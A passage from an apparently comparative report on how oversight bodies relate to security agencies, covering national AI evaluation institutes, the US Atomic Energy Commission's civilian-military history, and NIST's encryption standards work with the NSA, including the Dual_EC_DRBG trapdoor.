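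China has no close equivalent. Universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has represented the country abroad since early 2025 but has no regulatory power. The Cyberspace Administration of China has that power, and it shares its staff with an office of the Communist Party. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The seven bodies that issued the rules include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. "Security" here includes political control over what a chatbot may write. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 framework also lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks. There is little reliable public information about what the army or the intelligence services ask of the regulators.

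| Body | Host | Legal power over developers | Security partners | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department, with growing White House management | None of its own | NSA, defence and energy departments, CISA | Largely stopped since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Science department | None | National Cyber Security Centre, defence scientists, Home Office | Continues |
| EU AI Office | Commission's digital department | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | None with a formal say in its decisions | Publishes rules and guidance, protects company secrets |
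| Japan's institute | Agency under the economy ministry | None | Defence ministry, police, National Security Secretariat | Publishes guides |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | State and Party | Can require assessments and registration | Ministry of Public Security | Lists registered services, but not detailed test results |

The subjects vary least across the five places. Cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and loss of control appear on official lists in all of them, even though their political systems and relations with security agencies differ widely. The overlap probably reflects what the models can do and a shared body of research more than pressure from any one country's armed forces. Partnerships with security agencies are also common, because civilian evaluators have few other sources of knowledge about real attackers.

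An oversight body's legal power depends on national politics. The EU and China can compel developers, for very different reasons, while the American, British and Japanese bodies rely on cooperation. Fear of attacks alone is probably not enough to produce a strong regulator, since the United States lacks one even though its officials were alarmed enough in June to take a product off the market.

The UK and the US have the most in common of the countries in the table, but only the US ordered a general halt to publishing reports. UK AISI and CAISI both have a security remit, voluntary access to models and intelligence agencies as partners, and a former GCHQ official led UK AISI for part of the period. Close ties to intelligence agencies are therefore not enough to end publication, and the dispute in Washington over who would control evaluation is a more likely cause. The US is also the only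 country in the table known to give an intelligence agency, the NSA, authority over the threshold.

Five cases are too few to establish whether security pressure is the cause, particularly when they have influenced one another. British and American evaluators have tested models together, and most of the bodies monitor the same few companies. The United States also differs from Britain in that it is home to most of the leading developers, its intelligence agencies are larger, and its president can reorganise an agency like CAISI without Congress. Any of these could explain the difference in publication. Any influence that security agencies exercise in private would not appear in the table. No British or European institute is known to have faced a decision like the one on Fable 5, with a domestic company's main product at stake, so it is unclear whether they would remain as open in that situation.

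## The Atomic Energy Commission: civilian control and military demand

Outsiders can seldom see what security agencies ask of CAISI or UK AISI in private, but the US Atomic Energy Commission let its own historians read its secret files. The commission ran the American nuclear programme from January 1947 to January 1975. Congress put civilians in charge of it, yet by 1952 it was spending most of its money on bombs, bomb material and the plants that made that material. Unlike any AI oversight body, it also owned the dangerous material it supervised.

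### The Army's bill and McMahon's bill

The Army had built the first atomic bombs through its wartime Manhattan Project, and in 1945 it wanted a law to govern the work in peacetime. Kenneth Royall and William Marbury of the War Department wrote an early draft. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, they wanted experts to control nuclear energy with little political interference. Commissioners would serve indefinitely, the president would have limited power to remove them, and an administrator would run the organisation day to day. Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a later version in October.

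Congress and eventually President Truman rejected the May–Johnson bill because it gave the military too much power over nuclear technology, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. Many Manhattan Project scientists had campaigned against the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the fight turned these scientists, who feared that military oversight would damage research, into political activists.

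Some scientists supported the bill, however. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilians who had led American wartime research, testified for it, as did General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The bill also had a fault unrelated to the Army. A president could hardly have removed the commissioners, so they would have been almost as independent of voters as of generals.

Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, offered a rival bill that gave the armed forces very little say. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, which helped the senators who thought such a limited military role was too risky. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a military committee that the commission would have to consult, and McMahon's side accepted a version of it. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed a compromise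 text on 1 August, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. This sequence fits well with Terry Moe's theory of agencies as political bargains, since the losing side gained a permanent place inside the new institution.

### What the 1946 Act settled

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) had the president appoint five full-time members to the Atomic Energy Commission, with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, defined as plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else it judged capable of releasing large amounts of energy in a chain reaction.

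Civilian control meant that civilians gave the orders, though the work could still be mainly military. Congress wanted atomic energy to raise living standards and promote peace, but made this subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", so a commissioner who put bombs ahead of power stations was following the law.

| Question | Who decided | Part of the armed forces |
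|---|---|---|
| How much fissionable material to produce | The president, at least once a year | Could advise the commission and appeal |
| Whether to make bombs | The president, at least once a year | Could advise the commission and appeal |
| Whether to hand bombs to the armed forces | The president | Could ask for them |
| Which subjects counted as military | The Military Liaison Committee | Decided |
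| Which nuclear secrets to release | The commission | Could advise on weapons information and appeal |
| Who ran the weapons division | The commission | Supplied the director |

The secretaries of war and the navy chose the members of the Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult the committee on anything the committee itself considered military, including bomb design and secrecy. If the members thought the commission was harming the armed forces' work, they could complain to the two secretaries, either of whom could take the matter to the president. The committee could not veto the commission's decisions, but commissioners who expected the president to side with the military had good reason to give way before a dispute reached him.

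The head of the Division of Military Application had to belong to the armed forces. He kept his rank and military pay, and the commission paid the difference between that and the civilian salary. Like other staff on loan, he still depended on his own service for promotion.

Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went to it. Few other agencies dealt with a single congressional committee that was so powerful and knew so many of their secrets.

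The Act's secrecy rules rested on a new category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret from the start, until the commission decided that publishing it would not harm defence. Anyone who disclosed it intending to injure the United States faced up to twenty years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death. The FBI had to investigate the character and loyalty of the commission's employees.

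These rules restricted civilian research too, because a company could hardly design a power station without Restricted Data. But the civilian commission decided what to release, and Congress had told it to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas. The armed forces could only advise the commission and appeal its decisions to release information.

Opponents of the settlement kept trying to change it. The Senate did not confirm David Lilienthal, Truman's choice for chairman, and his fellow commissioners until April 1947, after a fight that included charges of Communist subversion. By that summer, at least six bills in Congress would have returned atomic energy to the Army, according to the notes to chapter eleven of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. The commission might not have survived if it had looked careless about defence.

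### How an order for bombs became a factory

The commission inherited very little from the Army. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of 1947 to 1952, describes the whole establishment as little more than the remains of the wartime project.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated how many bombs they needed. The commission's staff worked out how much plutonium and enriched uranium this would take and whether the existing plants could supply it. The president approved a production target, and Congress paid for new plants.

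In an example with invented numbers, the Joint Chiefs want 300 more bombs within three years, and each bomb takes 5 kilograms of plutonium. The commission therefore needs 1,500 kilograms, or 500 a year. If a new reactor makes 100 kilograms a year, the commission must build five, with the three years counted from when they are running. If its scientists can design a bomb that needs only 3 kilograms, three reactors are enough. The scientists could therefore change how many reactors a military demand requires, although the Joint Chiefs might respond to the more efficient design by asking for more bombs.

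Military demand grew quickly after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949 and the start of the Korean War in June 1950. Truman approved expansions in May and October 1950 and a much larger one in 1952. The commission hired the chemical company du Pont to build reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, and chose Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio for plants to enrich uranium. Contractors employed about 50,000 people on the programme at the end of 1947 and 136,000 five years later, more than 39,000 of them at Savannah River. The commission's own civilian staff grew only from about 4,700 to 6,700.

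Hewlett and Duncan list the commission's spending for each fiscal year. The shares in the table follow from their figures.

| Share of spending | 1949 | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weapons | 15% | 17% | 17% | 13% |
| Nuclear materials | 18% | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Plant construction | 40% | 38% | 48% | 61% |
| These three together | 73% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Physical sciences, biology and medicine | 7% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
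| Total spending, in millions of dollars | 632 | 671 | 954 | 1,766 |

Judged by the weapons line alone, military work seems to have become less important in 1952, when the government was building plants for a much larger arsenal. The combined figure overstates the military share, because some of the material and construction was for research. The accounting categories also changed over these years, but the military share must still have been large and rising. Spending on science grew from about $41 million to $59 million, so the bomb programme outgrew research rather than taking money away from it.

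Military officers held few of the senior posts. Two successive brigadier generals ran the Military Application division, and Rear Admiral John Gingrich headed security and intelligence for the first year or so, but civilians led almost all the other headquarters divisions. The commission became a weapons manufacturer under civilian managers. Otto Hintze's theory of soldiers moving into civilian offices would not have predicted this.

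The armed forces also wanted to hold the finished bombs. Truman refused in 1948, after months of argument between the commission and the Military Liaison Committee. During the Korean War he gave them non-nuclear components for bases in Britain and, in 1951, some complete weapons. By 1952 the growing number of bombs had become part of the argument, and the two sides reached a new agreement on custody. Civilians can more easily guard a few dozen bombs in one place than an arsenal that an air force expects to use at short notice.

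### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act gave the commissioners a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians appointed by the president. Its chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In October 1949, two months after the Soviet test, the commission asked the committee to consider whether the United States was doing enough for its defence. The committee heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee and a senior State Department official, among others (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

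The main issue was the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners estimated that the bomb could obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more. All eight advisers present opposed an all-out effort to build it. They did not object to military work in general, and they recommended producing more fissionable material and developing atomic bombs for the battlefield.

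In *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer (1949) and five other advisers argued that the dangers to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate opinion and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The majority answered the objection that the Soviet Union might build one anyway by arguing that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

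Supporters of the Super thought this reply missed the political danger that the Soviet Union, if it alone had the weapon, might intimidate America's allies without using it. They included the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and the commissioner Lewis Strauss. Senator McMahon had fought to keep the Army out of the commission, but as chairman of the Joint Committee he became one of the strongest advocates of its weapons work, and he pressed Truman to build the Super.

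The commissioners opposed the project three to two and told Truman that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". He asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to study it, while the Joint Chiefs argued for the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

The armed forces had no power to overrule the advisers, but they got what they wanted because the president overruled them, with strong encouragement from Congress and other scientists. The first full test, on 1 November 1952 in the Pacific, released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT, more than 800 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. It used a design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out in 1951. The advisers' technical doubts about the 1949 version had therefore been reasonable, but they had not foreseen how quickly someone would find a better design.

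### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with a security clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The next month Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, had Oppenheimer's clearance suspended. The charges included his ties to Communist friends and relatives before the war, false statements he had made to security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

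A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, questioned Oppenheimer closely about the 1949 advice. According to the extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said his opposition had not been permanent or unqualified, but he conceded that the opinion he signed opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed version of it. Roscoe Wilson, an air force general who had served on the Military Liaison Committee, testified that Oppenheimer's views had worried him for years.

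The hearing was hardly fair, since Strauss was receiving information from FBI surveillance of Oppenheimer while Oppenheimer prepared his defence. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* cite FBI records showing that the bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had approved wiretaps on Oppenheimer, and suggest that the bureau was also listening to his home telephone. The commission's official historians had thought that conversations inside his home remained private.

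The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance was due to expire. Henry Smyth, a physicist, dissented. The majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied that it was punishing him for his advice.

His lies to security officers give that denial some support. But the government had known about most of them when it cleared him in 1947, and the main change since then was his record on the hydrogen bomb. Civilians made every formal decision in the case. Even without an order from the armed forces, those decisions could make other scientists wonder what they might lose by giving unwelcome advice.

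The government published the transcript within weeks, without the passages it considered secret. Even that version has about 690,000 words (Wellerstein, 2015, *Oppenheimer, Unredacted*). The Energy Department released the missing passages in 2014 and vacated the 1954 decision in 2022.

### Bombs, power stations and safety in one agency

Private companies had very little to do with nuclear power before 1954 except as government contractors. In the autumn of 1952, manufacturers and electricity companies were asking for a larger role. One idea was a dual-purpose reactor, which would make plutonium for bombs and also produce electricity for sale. According to *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60*, a set of extracts from a later volume by Hewlett and Jack Holl, the commission's secretary, Roy Snapp, told President-elect Eisenhower that the plan would work only if the armed forces wanted more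 bombs.

In 1946 Congress declared that the effects of civilian atomic energy could not yet be known. Eisenhower proposed wider peaceful use of nuclear energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* contrasts the caution of 1946 with the confident opening of the 1954 Act, which called atomic energy capable of both peaceful and military use. The new law let companies own reactors under licence. The commission now had to make bombs, help an industry grow and protect the public from the hazards of both.

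These duties first came into conflict over fallout. The commission exploded twenty nuclear devices at its Nevada site in 1951 and 1952 and decided for itself whether people living downwind were safe. After tests in the spring of 1953, thousands of sheep died in Utah and Nevada. The commission denied that radiation was to blame, and ranchers who sued lost their case in 1956. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that the government had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

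On 1 March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test called Bravo was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Its fallout sickened people on the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The commission waited until February 1955 to publish a general account of fallout from such weapons. Its scientists were uncertain about the effects of low doses of radiation, and the reassuring answer was tempting because the commission could continue testing only if the public stayed calm. Touran (2019), in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, points out that the public learned of these dangers just as the government was trying to establish a peaceful nuclear industry.

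The commission faced a different pressure over reactor safety. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build the Fermi reactor near Detroit, using a new and poorly understood design. The commission's safety advisers wrote in June that they lacked the information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission granted a construction permit in August and tried to keep the advice confidential. Congress responded the next year by requiring the advisers to publish their reports on reactor applications. A trade union challenged the permit up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 without harming the public.

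The commission approved the Fermi reactor without a request from the military, because it wanted a civilian industry to succeed and the Joint Committee was impatient for results. In 1957 scientists at the commission's Brookhaven laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A revision in the mid-1960s, for larger reactors, produced much worse figures, and the commission kept it secret until 1973 to protect the industry's reputation.

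### Why Congress split the commission

The commission tried to separate regulating reactors from promoting them internally. In 1961 it made the head of its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who was responsible for promotion. But the same five commissioners still supervised both officials.

By the early 1970s few outsiders trusted this arrangement. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the commission had failed to take environmental law seriously when it licensed reactors. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own specialists doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. After the oil embargo of 1973, the White House and Congress also wanted one agency to develop all forms of energy, and such an agency could hardly regulate nuclear power impartially.

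In October 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, the promotion of nuclear power and the weapons work. The reform dealt with the conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them, but it kept weapons work and civilian energy research in one agency. Both are in the Energy Department today.

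### Soldiers, Congress or the commission's own experts

The best-known account of military dominance is Hewlett and Duncan's history, in which military requirements steadily overshadowed early hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy, especially after the summer of 1949. Hewlett and Duncan had complete access to the commission's files, but they told the story from the point of view of the five commissioners, to whom a demand for more bombs naturally looked like outside pressure. They also had to leave the numbers out of their account of the debates on weapons requirements, so readers cannot check how far the armed forces' requests exceeded what the commission would have built anyway. The President and the Bomb, a website on nuclear history, recommends treating Hewlett's volumes as a "first draft".

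Their own evidence shows that civilians often wanted the same things as the military. In early 1947, well before the Soviet test, Fermi supported giving weapons first priority, and Conant favoured new tests. In 1951 McMahon's committee and the armed forces were both asking for a larger expansion. When the commission prepared the 1952 plan, it had difficulty getting the armed forces to provide their requirements, a problem that an agency under simple military command would not have had.

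The neglect of civilian science also had several causes. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, accused Lilienthal of failing to support research for fear of offending conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. Hewlett and Duncan give a more mundane explanation. James Fisk, the director of research, had only $10 million for that fiscal year, thought it unwise to spread it over weak projects, and believed the law did not allow him to make grants to universities.

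Other historians put less weight on the armed forces. George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker describe in *Controlling the Atom* (1984) regulators who took reactor safety seriously but worked for commissioners and a Joint Committee eager to see reactors built. Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that electricity companies were slow to want nuclear power, that government experts created much of the demand for it, and that quarrels between specialists later undermined public confidence in it. These accounts explain the Fermi reactor far better than military dominance does, but they explain less about Savannah River, which the government built to make material for bombs.

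Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) traces even the secrecy to civilian physicists, who began withholding their papers on fission before the Army took charge, because they feared that German scientists would read them. The commissioners who inherited the system in 1947 could release information without the Army's permission, but in practice they had less freedom, because every release gave their opponents in Congress another reason to call them careless. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper criticised Lilienthal merely for printing photographs of the commission's plants in its annual reports.

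## NIST and the NSA: who sets civilian encryption standards

NIST, the civilian agency that houses CAISI, worked with the NSA on encryption for decades before either agency tested AI models. NIST sets the encryption standards for the American government's unclassified computers, an authority Congress confirmed in 1987. Yet in 2006 it published a standard that probably gave the NSA a secret way to read other people's messages.

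Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and the algorithm is the procedure that uses the key to scramble the message. An encryption standard describes an algorithm in enough detail for products from different companies to work together. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's standards, and many companies and foreign users choose to because one product that works everywhere is cheaper than several.

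The NSA defends American networks, so it has reason to want encryption standards that foreign spies cannot break. It also intercepts foreign communications, and because its targets may use the same products, it has reason to want standards it can break. The MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest pointed out that a standard that "only NSA could break" might seem to serve both purposes, but he thought it would need open political approval and would never get it. He was one of seven outside experts whose reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

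### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, invited proposals for an algorithm to protect unclassified government data. It received few and asked again in August 1974. IBM then submitted an algorithm, which the bureau chose after consulting the NSA. The algorithm became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

Critics soon objected that the DES key was too short. IBM's earlier algorithm, Lucifer, had used a 128-bit key, and DES was first proposed with 64 bits, but the final version had 56. An attacker without the key can try every possible one, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys, so a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit key.

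In 1998 a team used a $250,000 machine to decrypt a DES-encrypted message in 56 hours. The table shows how long the search would have taken with longer keys, assuming the machine ran at the same speed and tried the same share of possible keys before finding the right one.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for a similar search |
|---|---:|---:|
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 56 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | About 20 months |
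| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 107,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

Nobody in the 1970s could be sure how fast machines for finding encryption keys would improve. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day.

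*Unclassified Summary* (1978), a staff report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, examines claims that the NSA had sabotaged DES. The staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists they consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years. That forecast was reasonable, but the government kept DES in force into the 2000s.

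Two of the 2014 experts disagreed about the shorter key. Steven Lipner of Microsoft wrote that it made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, knew of no technical justification, since a 64-bit version would have been just as fast. NIST had no written record of the decision that could settle the matter.

The NSA's other contribution made DES stronger. IBM had changed the S-boxes, tables that replace one short group of bits with another, without explaining why. Some critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then uses the differences between the results to work out the key. The S-boxes in DES turned out to resist this attack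 well.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, wrote in 1994 that his team had known of this attack by 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. His account fits the Senate committee's earlier finding that the NSA had indirectly helped with the S-boxes and asked IBM not to discuss some sensitive results. According to Lipner, IBM's original S-boxes would have been much weaker against the attack.

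So the NSA had approved an algorithm that resisted a secret method of attack but had a key that a well-funded attacker might one day find by trying every possibility. That combination would have suited an agency with a large computing budget, but it doesn't prove that the NSA planned it. The civilians who adopted DES could not easily judge either change. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, told the committee that it considered the NSA the government's only source of competent expertise in cryptography.

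### The 1987 Act and the 1989 memorandum

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA's director a leading role in protecting government computers, including some that held only unclassified information. Many in Congress did not want a military agency to have that role in civilian offices. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for standards to protect sensitive but unclassified federal information, with technical advice from the NSA where appropriate. The commerce secretary would issue the standards, and the president could reject or change them. The president could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees if he used it.

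In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the Act. Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director, said it provided "a structure for discussions between NSA and us", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The memorandum set up a Technical Working Group, with three members from each agency, to review new security techniques before the public heard of them and make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime.

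NIST and the NSA each had three members, so the NSA could not outvote NIST, but it could stall a proposal. That helped whichever agency preferred no standard. The president could also intervene before a standard existed, so Congress might never receive the notice the Act required.

In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) argued to a House subcommittee, on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that NIST had granted the NSA more than the consultative role Congress intended. The memorandum also committed NIST to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without further evaluation, and to ask for the agency's help on all matters concerning cryptographic algorithms.

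NIST read the memorandum more narrowly, saying that the group would review only proposed research and could not approve standards. Socolar replied that the NSA could still delay a project that NIST considered justified. He accepted that the memorandum did not legally bind the commerce secretary and that NIST might exercise strong control in practice.

### Digital signatures and the Clipper chip

Four years later, GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) found that NIST had followed the NSA's lead on some standards. According to the report, NIST began work in 1982 on a standard for public-key encryption but stopped at the NSA's request. In public-key encryption, each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one private, so two strangers can exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key.

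NIST tried again in 1989, this time with the NSA's help. It wanted one algorithm that could verify a sender's identity, detect changes to a message and keep the message private. The standard it proposed in 1991 used an NSA algorithm that could not keep messages private, because of concerns at the NSA and the FBI, though it did the other two tasks. According to GAO, the agencies discussed such algorithms mainly in classified meetings and spent years on a proposal before asking for public comment. Most companies used a rival algorithm, RSA, which could do all three, so the NSA's influence over the standard gave it little control over what people bought.

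In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a more open way for the government to read encrypted messages. The chip, based on technology the NSA had developed, would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm and an 80-bit key. Two government agencies, one of them NIST, would each hold part of the information needed to decrypt a call and release it for a lawful wiretap.

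NIST approved the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994 despite hostile comments. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted guarantees that the government would not later ban other encryption, according to NIST's notice in the Federal Register (1994). NIST answered that nobody outside government had to use the chip and that the administration would not propose such a ban. Few people wanted a telephone whose encryption the government could unlock, and the project failed.

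### How Dual_EC_DRBG could leak its secrets

Even a strong encryption algorithm is useless if an attacker can guess the keys. Computers usually make keys with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short unpredictable seed into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the series can reconstruct the keys.

The NSA contributed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to a committee that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST, also a member, adapted the committee's work into its own 2006 standard. The generator is based on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a special rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by five means adding five copies of it. There is no known practical way to work out a very large multiplier from only the original point and the result.

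The generator uses two fixed, public points, P and Q, and a secret number called its state. At each step it multiplies Q by the state to get its output, and P by the state to get the next state. The danger is easier to see if P and Q are ordinary numbers. Suppose Q is 7, P is 21 and the state is 5. The output is 5 × 7 = 35, and the next state is 5 × 21 = 105. Someone who knows that P is three times Q can multiply the output by 3 to get the next state, 105, and then calculate every later output without needing to know the first state.

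Anyone can see that 21 is three times 7, but no one can feasibly calculate the multiplier that links the points P and Q on the curve. Whoever chooses the points, however, can pick them so as to know the multiplier, and the NSA supplied both points.

The real generator also dropped a few bits from each result, usually 16, so an attacker had to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output, which a computer can do quickly. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased because the generator kept too many bits. Dropping more bits would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical, since each additional dropped bit doubles the number of guesses. The NSA told NIST that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

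### The warnings and the withdrawal

NIST had earlier reasons for doubt. In October 2004 its staff asked a contractor where the points P and Q had come from, and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005 members of the financial committee knew that whoever chose the points could have a trapdoor. In January of that year, two cryptographers described the danger and a way to avoid it in a patent application.

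The committee and NIST responded by letting users generate their own points, but this gave little protection. The standard advised users to keep the original points, and products needed those points to pass the government's certification tests. NIST knew of nobody who had asked to certify a product with different points. More than 50 certified products included the generator, though many may never have used it.

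The public warning came in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack at a leading cryptography conference. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, then discussed it in *Wired*. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* cites reports that the agency had used its influence over NIST to put a trapdoor into the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days of the September publication, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. NIST removed it from a draft of the standard in April 2014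 and from the final version in 2015.

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knew the multiplier. In the reports for the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, Felten called a trapdoor "highly likely" and Rivest called it almost certain, while Lipner saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage by either agency. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, concluded that NIST had been negligent but said he had too little information to judge whether it had been complicit.

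The NSA had told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and argued that changing them would waste existing investment. The Defense Department was already using the generator. Preneel thought the argument about investment very weak, because two computers can communicate even if they generate their random numbers in different ways. NIST could have let new users choose new points without disturbing anyone. It could also have publicly chosen random points itself, using a method outsiders could check.

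A trapdoor can also help the country's enemies. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American company, disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q with a different point. Whoever chose the new point could probably decrypt customers' traffic.

### What the 2014 review found

NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked for the review in early 2014. The seven experts included cryptographers and executives from Google, Microsoft and Visa. They found that NIST had no expert in elliptic curves when it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. Its staff had many other projects and concentrated on the generators they understood best. Rivest wrote that NIST had "just a handful of cryptographers", while the NSA had more than any other organisation in the world.

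The NSA does not seem to have needed a formal veto. The 1987 Act still gave NIST the decision, and NIST accepted the NSA's advice. None of the seven experts reported that the NSA had used the 1989 appeal procedure over the generator. Formal authority is less useful to an agency that cannot check what it is told, as Pfeffer and Salancik's theory of resource dependence predicts. The NSA's advice on the S-boxes had improved DES, and in the 1990s it corrected a flaw in another standard, again without publishing its reasons. NIST would have lost those improvements if it had rejected every unexplained suggestion, but accepting them all meant that it also accepted Dual_EC_DRBG.

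But a shortage of experts cannot be the whole explanation, since NIST knew by 2005 that the algorithm could have a trapdoor and did not need to prove that it had one. One of its staff told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Ellen Richey of Visa stressed that long-standing colleagues trusted each other and that the committee paid little attention to outsiders. Lipner advised NIST's staff not to defer to people from other agencies because of their rank, experience or friendship. More cryptographers would help with these problems only if they were also willing to refuse requests from such people.

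The review took only a few months, and the experts wrote their reports before they could examine most of the original documents. The NSA had to review its correspondence with NIST before the experts could see it, and it sent nobody to their main meeting.

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more specialists, document its decisions and use open competitions where appropriate. The committee said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess and reject it. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in other standards. If the NSA refused to answer, he wanted NIST to replace any standard the NSA had significantly influenced, unless outsiders could verify a proof of its security.

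The experts differed on how separate the two agencies should be. A 2002 law requires NIST to coordinate with the NSA, a requirement Preneel would ideally have ended. Lipner thought it would be foolish to give up the NSA's knowledge and wanted NIST to take disputes to the White House. Richey opposed appeals to higher officials unless those officials shared NIST's purely technical mission. Her caution seems reasonable, since a president's staff might side with the NSA.

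### What NIST changed

NIST (2015) replied to the recommendations in February 2015. It had directed an additional $6 million to its work on cryptography, partly for outside research, and planned to hire more experts. It would publish all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. People could appeal if they thought NIST had not followed its own procedures, but not because they disliked the standard. NIST proposed to withdraw six old standards, including the one for the Clipper chip.

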